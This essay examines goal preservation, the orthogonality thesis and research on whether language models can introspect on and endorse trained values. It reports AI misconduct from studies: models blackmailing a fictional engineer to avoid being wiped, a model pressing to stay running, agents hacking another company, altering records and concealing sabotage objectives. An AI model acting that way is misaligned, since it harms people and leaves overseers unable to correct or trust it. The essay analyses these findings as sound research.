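So the agent keeps its goal. It judges both futures by the goal it has now, and a future self with a different goal would tend to pursue that goal and make fewer paperclips. U doesn't count how well the ecosystems would do or how content the future self would be to preserve them. The same reasoning works for almost any goal that extends into the future.

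This is goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. It covers only final goals, since a sensible agent will drop a subgoal as soon as it learns of a better route. He thinks goal preservation could matter more than survival for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running if another copy has the same goal.

Goal preservation isn't a drive like hunger. Stephen Omohundro, who described it before Bostrom, called such tendencies "basic drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading and points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although most people have good reasons to do it. The maximizer also differs from Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to have his craving and would take steps to get it back if he lost it. The maximizer need have no attitude to its goal beyond the calculation that keeping it leads to more paperclips.

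For the same reason, the maximizer will give up its goal if doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximizer and reads its source code. If the maximizer refuses to adopt that goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

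A payment can be enough without a threat. In the example above, suppose somebody offers S paperclips in return for the switch, and the maximizer thinks the probability that they will pay is p. It should accept if

5,000 + p × S > 900,000

With p at 0.95, it should hold out for a little over 942,000 paperclips. It has to settle the question of trust before the switch, because afterward it will have no interest in collecting. Häggström notes that the blackmail might not work on an agent that uses functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to protect agents from blackmail.

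Bostrom lists some less dramatic exceptions. An agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that they will trust it and make deals with it. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and rarely makes a difference. So a maximizer's goal is stable in most circumstances, but anyone who can offer or threaten enough can change it.

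In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object that the argument gets rationality wrong. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has. Before it abandons the goal, it hasn't failed to pursue it, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. This seems right about people. A woman who planned to learn Italian and stops caring about it hasn't made a mistake about means and ends.

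But we can predict from the calculation above that the maximizer will keep its goal, without assuming that it would be irrational to abandon it. Rewriting U is one of the actions available to the maximizer, and its program selects whichever action leads to the most paperclips. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the claim that every intelligent agent will preserve its goals because intelligence includes being rational about means. An agent that doesn't choose by adding up long-run consequences might drop a goal without making a mistake in its reasoning.

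### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. According to Häggström, they reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

For the AI to get out of control, it would presumably need general intelligence, which includes all the cognitive abilities people have, at a higher level. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in service of a given goal. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might not be so dangerous. An AI with general intelligence could also think about ethics, and would notice that it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips. Müller and Cannon conclude that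 no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true, the one that AI could get out of control and the orthogonality thesis.

They ask which of four claims about an intelligent agent their opponents believe. Häggström, a mathematician who has written a good deal about AI risk, responds to each.

- *It can't reflect on its goals.* Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything that people can.
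- *It can, but wouldn't.* He is unsure. It would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals. People question their final goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he thinks this could depend on the design.
- *It would reflect, but never revise.* He accepts this with exceptions. The agent needs a standard for deciding whether another goal would be better, and the only one it has is its present goal. So it would rarely or never change except in situations like the ultimatum.
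- *It would revise, but not act on the revised goal.* He rejects this too, because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve.

The last answer works only for goals in Häggström's sense. An unwilling addict has revised what he values but keeps taking the drug. Similarly, a designer could build a machine that stores one goal and acts on another. But if we're worried about what a machine will do, the goal it acts on is the one that matters.

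The third answer resolves the dilemma. The agent is fully able to think about ethics. It could write an excellent essay on why paperclips are worthless and then go back to making them, because the essay's arguments are irrelevant to how many paperclips there will be.

Häggström's treatment of a related example goes too far. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI with the goal of winning at Go should realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that for this AI, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim about killing is false and a superintelligence would avoid believing it. But the AI would surely know what people mean when they call killing wrong, and could agree that killing is wrong in that sense. It wouldn't follow that this belief would motivate it. Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the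 AI's own goal, such as the number of times that someone breaks the Ten Commandments, and he grants that the issue remains unsettled if there are objective moral truths. For such truths to matter here, they would have to motivate anyone who understands them, and even then Bostrom's first way of doing without Hume would still be available.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that ecosystems matter more, and switch goals. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but something like maximizing paperclips until a worthier goal came along. But if every change of goal proves that the original goal was different, then "a maximizer keeps its goal" can't turn out to be false, and it doesn't help us predict a machine whose goal people have had to guess from its behaviour. The calculation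 is a better defence of the thesis because it starts from a known U, but it applies to a machine only if we have independent reasons to think that the machine works that way.

In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen argues that goals friendly to humans are too abstract for programmers to write down in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn complex goals and therefore reason about them. In doing so, it would try to make them coherent. He adds that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, which should be especially clear to a superintelligence, so its reasoning might take other agents' goals into account, as ethics does.

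Petersen is right that an agent with a vague, complicated goal has to work out what the goal means. An agent that wants people to flourish, for example, will have to decide what flourishing is. But it can do this while treating other agents' goals only as facts about the world, just as Caligula can be perfectly coherent in his cruelty. And a goal of counting paperclips leaves much less to work out, so Petersen's argument gives little reassurance about an agent whose designers gave it a simple goal.

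### Is an implanted goal only a compulsion?

In an online discussion of the thesis, one commenter suggested that engineers could at most give a general intelligence a compulsion to make paperclips. In the commenter's view, the AI would delay acting on the compulsion while it developed mining and space travel. It would never turn all its resources into paperclips, since it could then make no more, and it might well modify itself to remove the compulsion.

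Delaying paperclip production doesn't show that an agent makes paperclips only out of compulsion. An agent that wants to make as many as possible before the end of the universe has good reason to spend a very long time on mining and space travel first. It would turn its last resources into paperclips only when investing them further would no longer increase the total.

In reply to the suggestion that the AI would remove its compulsion, a defender of the thesis said he meant a utility function that the AI would use to choose everything it did, not a compulsion. The difference matters because an agent has reason to remove a compulsion only if it interferes with some other goal. Scott Alexander would press a button that removed his urge to eat a cookie because he also wants to keep to his diet. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no other goal that would give it a reason to press the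 button.

The objection does hold for some AI designs. If engineers trained a desire for paperclips into a system that already had many other motives, the desire would interfere with them, much as a craving does, and the system might well decide to remove it. Whether a paperclip goal would be a compulsion therefore depends on what else the agent wants.

### Why assume that the goal is fixed?

A writer on LessWrong has asked why so many people who discuss AI risk assume that all of a system's abilities would serve one fixed terminal goal. Some people now call such an agent a wrapper-mind, because the goal is wrapped around everything else. The writer points out that humans became much more capable than other apes without this structure. People's goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. The argument for goal preservation explains why an agent that already has a fixed goal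 would keep it, but not how an agent would come to have one.

One reply is that an unstable agent has reasons to make itself stable. A woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon has an obvious reason, while she is human, to lock the werewolf up. If she and the werewolf keep undoing each other's work, both may do better to agree on a compromise and stick to it. But much change involves no such conflict. The student who took up chemistry for the salary and came to love it had no reason to prevent the change. The reply also assumes that each stage of the agent cares about what happens after its turn ends.

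*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* looks to training instead. Suppose that an optimization process keeps adjusting an agent to score well on some target. Any other goal the agent has will sometimes distract it from the target and cost it points, so the process will weaken that goal, and will do so faster the more distracting it is. In the end only the target remains. (The essay doesn't suggest that engineers could easily choose which goal this is. It calls aligning such a mind to a given goal very difficult.)

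Training can correct only what affects the score, so a stray goal that never lowers the score during training will remain. Natural selection has shaped animals for far longer than anyone will train an AI, yet it produced a craving for salt and a liking for sex even with contraception, rather than a wish to leave descendants. Training could easily produce a similar mismatch, although engineers can change a machine's design more freely than evolution can change a brain.

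Other commenters expect a learning machine to have many values that depend on the situation. When it meets a new kind of problem, its old values may be no guide, and it will need to adopt a new one without letting that value override the rest. They compare this to moral philosophy, where someone who has always tried to be kind and not steal may take up utilitarianism to decide which charity to support, then restrict it when it implies that they should steal. If machines learn like this, we should expect them to change their values on reflection, as people do. This is a reasonable guess, but trained language models provide better evidence than either analogy.

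An agent can also have a fixed goal and still accept correction. In a design associated with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the agent is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. If someone stops it from fetching coffee, it learns something about its task. This changes its estimate of what people want but not its underlying goal of doing what they want, so whether its goal has changed depends partly on how the goal is described.

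Shifting goals would not make a machine safe either, because money, computing power and freedom from interference could still be useful for whatever goal it had at the time.

### Would competition wear the goal away?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that a superintelligence needn't care about humans. But it argues that we shouldn't expect an agent that reflects on and improves itself to keep a simple goal it acquired in training.

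The argument is that the goal would be a burden to the agent. "Paperclip" is a concept for objects of human size. As the agent's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep translating the concept into its new terms, resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals without that burden. Agents that valued intelligence for its own sake would gradually win, so intelligence, at first only a means for many agents, would become the goal of those that survived. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar case, and compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, where the pencil may stand for some time but will eventually fall and stay down.

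Using even a small share of its resources to make paperclips could leave the maximizer far behind a rival. In a hypothetical case, the two start with equal resources, and the rival doubles its resources every year by reinvesting all of them. If the maximizer uses 1% of its resources each year to make paperclips and reinvests the rest, its resources grow by a factor of 1.98 instead. After 100 years it has about 37% as much as its rival, and after 500 years less than 1%.

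An obvious objection is that a clever maximizer wouldn't make any paperclips yet. It would reinvest everything, just as its rival does, until it was safe to stop. The essay accepts that an agent can do science and collect computing power "for now" without valuing them in themselves, but answers that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises. But the maximizer's only disadvantage would then be having to remember what a paperclip is, and it's hard to believe that this would decide a struggle between superintelligences.

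Critics on LessWrong complained that the essay attacks a view few people hold. One said that the thesis is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and that it is trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. Another doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful, and small, simple programs that copied themselves quickly might beat clever ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing to run the universe.

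The essay concedes that a lot depends on whether a single agent could come to dominate, since a maximizer might get ahead quickly and eliminate its rivals. It argues that ruling everything would still be hard, because the agent would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. In the discussion afterwards, the British Empire served as an example of a dominant power that stagnated and broke up anyway. But the difficulty of ruling gives the maximizer a reason to become more intelligent as a means to making paperclips, and it could do that without coming to want anything else.

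The essay does list findings that would count against it, including capable models that preserve their literal training targets when their concepts change, and self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards more general ones. These tests concern what happens to real systems, so even if the essay passed all of them, that would not affect Bostrom's claim about what is possible.

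The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raises a different objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He thinks no intelligence could do without some such values, because the real world offers far too many possible actions and outcomes for any computer to evaluate. This is a version of the frame problem in philosophy. A system that kept its intelligence apart from its values couldn't tell which possibilities were relevant, and no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function.

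He also argues that AI has no motive for self-preservation or domination. Animals have these motives because they must keep themselves alive and their ancestors competed for resources, whereas a language model has no body to maintain and gets its goals from its users.

The argument about motives doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which would resist being turned off only because it couldn't make paperclips afterwards. Heylighen uses the frame problem to rule out that reasoning too. But people can't compute the value of every outcome either, and they can still work out that they won't finish a novel if they die next week. An agent that only approximates its utility function could reach the same conclusion. Learning from human text what is relevant doesn't determine what the agent will want, since a con man also needs an excellent sense of what matters to his victims. Heylighen has a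 good case against a perfect maximizer, and against the idea that training on human text doesn't affect a model's values, but neither point shows that an intelligent system with a bad goal is impossible.

### Do people change their goals because they can't see them?

A defender of goal preservation has to explain why human beings, the only highly intelligent agents we know well, change their goals. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Häggström says more bluntly that people lack "introspective transparency", so they try one purpose in life after another and are easily influenced by their culture. On this view, the maximizer keeps its goal because it knows what it wants, without the confusion that leads people to change theirs.

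The comments on Armstrong's draft contain the most detailed dispute about this. One reader suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that the same ability might lead every such AI to adopt the same goal. Philosophers dislike arbitrariness, the reader argued, and might eventually decide that every goal is arbitrary except, say, pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The reader claimed only that nobody knew enough to call this very unlikely. Armstrong found the idea extraordinary and asked whether it would still sound plausible with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability".

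Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already had. If the agent could inspect that goal, it would have no reason to look for a less arbitrary one. The commenter suspected that people philosophize about what their goals ought to be only because they can't inspect the goals they have.

The first reader replied that the problem might be worse than poor access, because people may have no goals in the strict sense, only "pseudo-goals" such as behavioural tendencies and vaguely stated values. These may be too weak to make anyone think that a goal must be kept, and it isn't clear what keeping one would involve. If evolution nearly always produces creatures like us, philosophy might be their only way to get real goals. The other commenter thought that people do have real goals, though they pursue them inconsistently, and that a philosophical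 argument still wouldn't make an agent with a goal in the strong sense give it up.

Most of the arguments about orthogonality don't depend on whether people can access their own motives. This is true of Bostrom's thesis, Armstrong's defence of it, the calculation about paperclips, the timing problem, Müller and Cannon's dilemma and the argument from selection pressure. Only the claim that people revise their goals because they can't see them requires motives to be inaccessible. Bostrom, Häggström and the commenter use that claim to argue that human beings don't count as evidence against goal preservation. Heylighen relies on a similar premise when he says that people can't program their values into a machine because they are unaware of most of them. But he could drop it, since he also thinks that values are too numerous and too dependent on context to write down. The suggestion about pseudo-goals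 is a different claim, because a goal that doesn't exist can't be hidden from anyone.

The evidence for the premise is mixed. People's descriptions of their motives hardly match the stories they write about pictures, and business students forgot some of their most important objectives. But people choosing between homes were quite accurate in reporting what they cared about. People may find it harder to tell which of the things they care about are terminal goals.

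Even if the premise were true, it wouldn't explain enough. Häggström compares the maximizer's dedication to that of an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. That addict may know what he wants and hate wanting it. He would change if he could because he also wants other things, such as his mother's trust, and no amount of introspection would remove the conflict. A maximizer has only one goal, so it can't have this conflict. If Byrnes is right about approval, people also have an innate reason to care which desires they have, and that reason would apply equally to someone who knew all her motives.

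## Language models trained to have preferences: can they report and endorse them?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, fall somewhere between a paperclip maximizer, which can look up its own goal, and the many people who can't say much about theirs. A language model produces text a piece at a time, based on the text so far and on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Either the text or the parameters can give it a goal.

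### A goal in the instructions and a goal left by training

The simplest way to give a language model a goal is to write it in the instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a fictional scenario in which the instructions tell a model to serve American interests. The model then learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that decided to blackmail Kyle often cited the instruction, reasoning that their primary goal was to serve American interests and that they couldn't do so once wiped.

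A goal like this resembles MYCIN's Rule 092 in that somebody else wrote it and the model can quote it when asked why it did something. But MYCIN always applied Rule 092 the same way, whereas what a language model does with an instruction depends on its training. After Anthropic trained an experimental version of Claude on conversations about ethical dilemmas, the model reasoned that it was meant to serve American interests by legitimate means and that its operators were entitled to replace it. The instruction was the same in both cases, so it can't have been all that the model was pursuing.

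Training can also give a model a goal that no instruction mentions and that is not written down anywhere as readable text. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on examples, adjusting its parameters to make similar responses more likely. If every example favours flats with good natural light, the model will tend to favour such flats in new choices, even if no example states that preference.

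A disposition of this kind is more like a human drive, because it comes from outside and works without anyone stating it. But salt hunger depends on the state of the body, and a model has no body. Trained dispositions can also be much easier to remove than hunger. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless, unrelated material could erase a behaviour it had learned earlier while leaving its abilities intact.

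The two kinds of goal are not always easy to separate. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, so the model was able to recite text stored only in its parameters. However, a model that recites a description of values might not act on them. A model might also have values that affect its behavior but that it can't describe. To test for this, researchers have to give a model preferences that no document describes.

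### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing rental homes, was one of the researchers, and the two studies have very similar designs.

They invented 100 choosers, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and for each chooser a computer drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. As in the study of rental homes, an option's value was the weighted sum of its attributes, and the chooser always took the option with the higher value.

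Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer a small condo as a large one. The training data included 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and worked out which weights best fitted them. These fitted weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well. Finally, the researchers asked the models to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without giving a decision. The correlations between reported and fitted weights were:

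| Version of the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had deliberately given them. When the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. In one of the studies of rental homes, the correlation for people was 0.80.

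The models can't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the original models did hardly better than chance. They can't have inferred them from their own earlier choices either, since each question came in a separate conversation that contained none. In this respect the test was stricter than the one for people, who had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them.

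But it doesn't follow that the models introspected, and Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for this. Training on the choices might also have made the models likely to report the right numbers without examining anything when asked.

An earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, on which this one builds, has the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then say which tendency they had, with significant accuracy and without any examples in the prompt. They may have had some access to the tendency. But training a model to choose like a gambler might also train it to say it likes risk, as gamblers do. The description would then be true because the same training produced both the choices and the description. This explanation is less convincing for Macbeth's weights, since no familiar type of person has exactly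 his preferences about condos.

### Learning to choose and learning to say

Such side effects do happen. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 500 questions so that its answers contained randomly assigned first or second words. The model then became better at predicting what its first word would be in reply to a given question, although it had never seen a question like that in training. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to associate a word with each question, and that asking about the answer brought up the same word. This would not require the model to be able to inspect itself.

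A better test would compare a model's account of itself with an observer's, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on data about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models predicted it. Its predictions also changed when the researchers changed its behaviour, which wouldn't happen if it were repeating a fixed description of itself.

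The model may have done this by simulation. A woman can predict whether she would enjoy a dish by imagining eating it, and she may be right without knowing why. Similarly, a model could work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. This is a kind of self-knowledge that outsiders lack, but it isn't knowledge of a goal. Models have done worse on other tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a model's judgements about its own knowledge of language matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities given by other models. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

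In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked at what happens inside the model. They repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Early in training, the largest model's choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate. In two of them, reports correlated negatively with choices, which the researchers can't explain.

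So a model can have a preference before it can state it. The early version of the large model resembles a person whose picture stories suggest a motive that she doesn't mention on a questionnaire. The case is clearer for the model, because the experimenters trained this preference into the model and could check it against the model's choices. With the person, critics can doubt whether the stories measure a motive at all.

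A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed groups of trained layers to see where the preference was held, and found that it had moved five or six layers earlier in the version that could report it. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use only information that is available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a medium-sized model that had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40. Its reports were markedly better.

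They then made 32 pairs of small add-ons to the large model. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data, but one was built on the version that reported accurately and the other on the version that didn't. For each add-on, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the add-on on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full add-on's effect.

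This is good evidence that the accurate models' reports and choices partly shared a cause. A model that had learned the right numbers separately would probably show less overlap. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't reliably tell which group an individual model belongs to. An add-on with accurate reports and a low score may be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator". Nisbett and Wilson thought this description fit most people who explain themselves correctly.

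All of these experiments are also limited because the model reports the weights it uses when choosing on behalf of Macbeth. An estate agent can know exactly what a client wants in a flat without wanting it herself. The experiments show that a model can state a learned pattern of choice, but they don't show that it pursues anything for its own sake.

### A concept inserted from outside

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to get around the problem of learned answers by changing a model's internal state and asking the model whether it noticed. He counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if the description is accurate, depends causally on the state, and was not inferred from the model's own output. The model must also register the fact about its state before putting it into words, but Lindsey says his experiments give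 only indirect evidence that models do this.

In one example, he recorded the activity within Claude Opus 4.1 as it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted the activity for a comparable text without them to get a pattern that represented capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

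Lindsey repeated this with patterns for 50 random words. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. The injections didn't simply make the model say yes, because they had no such effect on unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

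Another of Lindsey's experiments is a little like the card trick with the photographs. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked about it. Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity at an earlier point, it accepted the word as intentional. Some people in the card trick found their reasons in the photograph in front of them, whereas the model's answer apparently drew on something about its own earlier state, and was wrong because Lindsey had tampered with that state.

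Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity. Four freely downloadable models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's model, which outsiders can't modify. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could tell something was wrong without identifying the injected concept. Claude did name the concept in its successful trials, so models may differ in this ability.

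Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection", in the strong sense, for systems that represent their own states as states. Always telling the two cases apart would not be enough to meet this standard. They point out that a programmer could write a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The message would be reliable, but the program, like a thermostat, would not be thinking about its own state.

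How much this matters depends on what we want the report for. If we only want to know whether to believe a model that says it cares about noise, a reliable causal link between the preference and the report is enough. To endorse the preference, the model would also have to consider it and take some attitude to it. No experiment described here shows a model doing this with a preference it found in itself. Lindsey's injected concepts are not preferences, since nothing suggests that a model with "bread" injected into its activity wants bread.

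### Goals a model might conceal

A model may also be able to report a goal but not do so, just as a person might hide a love of power on a questionnaire.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When later given sabotage tasks and interrogated, the trained models were more likely to confess the details of their hidden objectives, even under pressure from the prompt to conceal them. Learning to admit factual errors evidently made the models more candid about their objectives too.

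The result is evidence about honesty more than introspection. If a hidden objective is in the model's instructions, the model can report it by reading them. If a transcript of the sabotage is still in the conversation, the model can infer the objective from what it did, as any other reader could. The model would have to get the answer from its own parameters only if the objective came from training and the conversation contained no record of its behaviour.

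When a model's own account is missing or untrustworthy, investigators have to rely on its behaviour and any reasoning it has written down. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines OpenAI agents that left their assigned task to hack another company. METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program scoring them worked.

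### Does teaching reasons work better than teaching rules?

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text in training to shape what its models value. The document is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues). It also gives reasons for the values, and Anthropic believes that explaining its intentions thoroughly makes good values more likely to develop in training.

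The best evidence for that belief comes from the company's own experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could achieve a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to do such things in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then made new examples, giving the model that wrote them extra instructions to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight. They deleted those instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every example, but now it usually discussed its values while doing so. Training on the best set of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

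A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a much larger set of examples that were more like the test. Claude rewrote each answer in the small set to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

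These effects are large, but most of them come from comparing examples that contain reasoning with examples that contain less of it, not from comparing reasons with rules. Better answers also differ from worse ones in more than their reasoning. The improvement doesn't cover everything a model might do. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog later described agents in simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a change to some code.

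De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a much simpler behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other things, such as what present to buy someone. It boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

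They call that sentence a reason, but it is really a rule, since it doesn't explain why anything should be boxed. The experiment therefore suggests that stating a rule can work much better than just giving examples of it. But some of the benefit of adding an explanation may come from adding any words at all. A sentence irrelevant to boxing, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the figure to 62.5%, and the researchers don't know why. The other irrelevant sentences all helped too, but less.

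Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how a model should behave and why. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which spec they had learned about. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the value behind it, as Kowalski's louse showed, and the models seem to have learned from the documents which interpretation to adopt. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explain the behaviour as a result of the value, not just mention the two together.

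All this makes it fairly likely that teaching reasons changes behaviour more than teaching examples alone, and perhaps more than teaching rules. But the reasons don't have to be good ones. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a small model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The version trained on the most explicit arguments for this, such as the loss of unfinished work, showed the strongest self-preservation. In one test it played a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, not a pitch, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

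Training on reasons strengthens the goal that the reasons favour, whether or not that goal is worth strengthening. These results therefore don't support the view, which a critic of Hume might hope is true, that a model behaves better after learning reasons because it sees that the reasons are right.

### What a model's endorsement is worth

Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will examine the values in the constitution and come to endorse them as its own, rather than merely obey them.

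Anthropic has asked its models whether they endorse the document. *Claude's Constitution*, an online summary that shares the document's title, describes an experiment in which researchers gave four models the full text and asked each one 25 times. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed the document, after discussing some tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. In one response, a model wrote that the values "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

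Anthropic trained Claude models on the constitution, and the same training that gave them its values would be expected to make them approve of those values. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the values are good. Claude models are also listed among the constitution's contributors. Anthropic agrees that Claude's approval isn't strong evidence that it got the values right.

Bayes' theorem shows how little such agreement may be worth. After a model says yes, the odds that its values are good are

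new odds = old odds × P(yes if the values are good) / P(yes if the values are bad)

Suppose that a model would approve of a good document with probability 0.9 and of a bad one with probability 0.3. Its approval then triples the odds that the document is good. Now suppose that training on any document makes the model approve of it with probability 0.95. The fraction is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and approval doesn't change the odds at all. (The probabilities are invented.)

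The different rates of endorsement suggest that approval isn't quite automatic, since Sonnet and Haiku often held back. But we can't infer much from those rates about how strong the approval is as evidence. Haiku, a smaller model, may have had reservations, learned the document less thoroughly or just preferred not to begin with a plain yes. Anthropic could learn more by training one copy of a model on the real constitution and another on a version with a few provisions reversed. If both copies approved equally often, their approval would be worthless as evidence. If the second copy objected to the reversed provisions, it would be judging the document by some standard that training on it hadn't overwritten.

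People are in a partly similar position, since upbringing gives a person both her values and many of the standards by which she judges them. On Frankfurt's view, it wouldn't matter that Anthropic had produced Claude's satisfaction with its values, just as the source of the indoctrinated man's satisfaction doesn't matter. It would matter whether Claude is satisfied or only produces sentences expressing satisfaction, and asking the model 25 times can't settle that.

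A person's values also come from more independent sources than a model's do. Huckleberry Finn's town shaped his conscience, but it couldn't remove his sympathy for Jim or control what happened to him on the raft. A developer has much more control, because it can keep adjusting a model's training until it gets the answers it wants. But the model first learns from an enormous amount of text by people who disagree with one another, so it isn't wholly a product of its developer's opinions. If something in Claude could play the part of Huck's sympathy, it probably came from that text.

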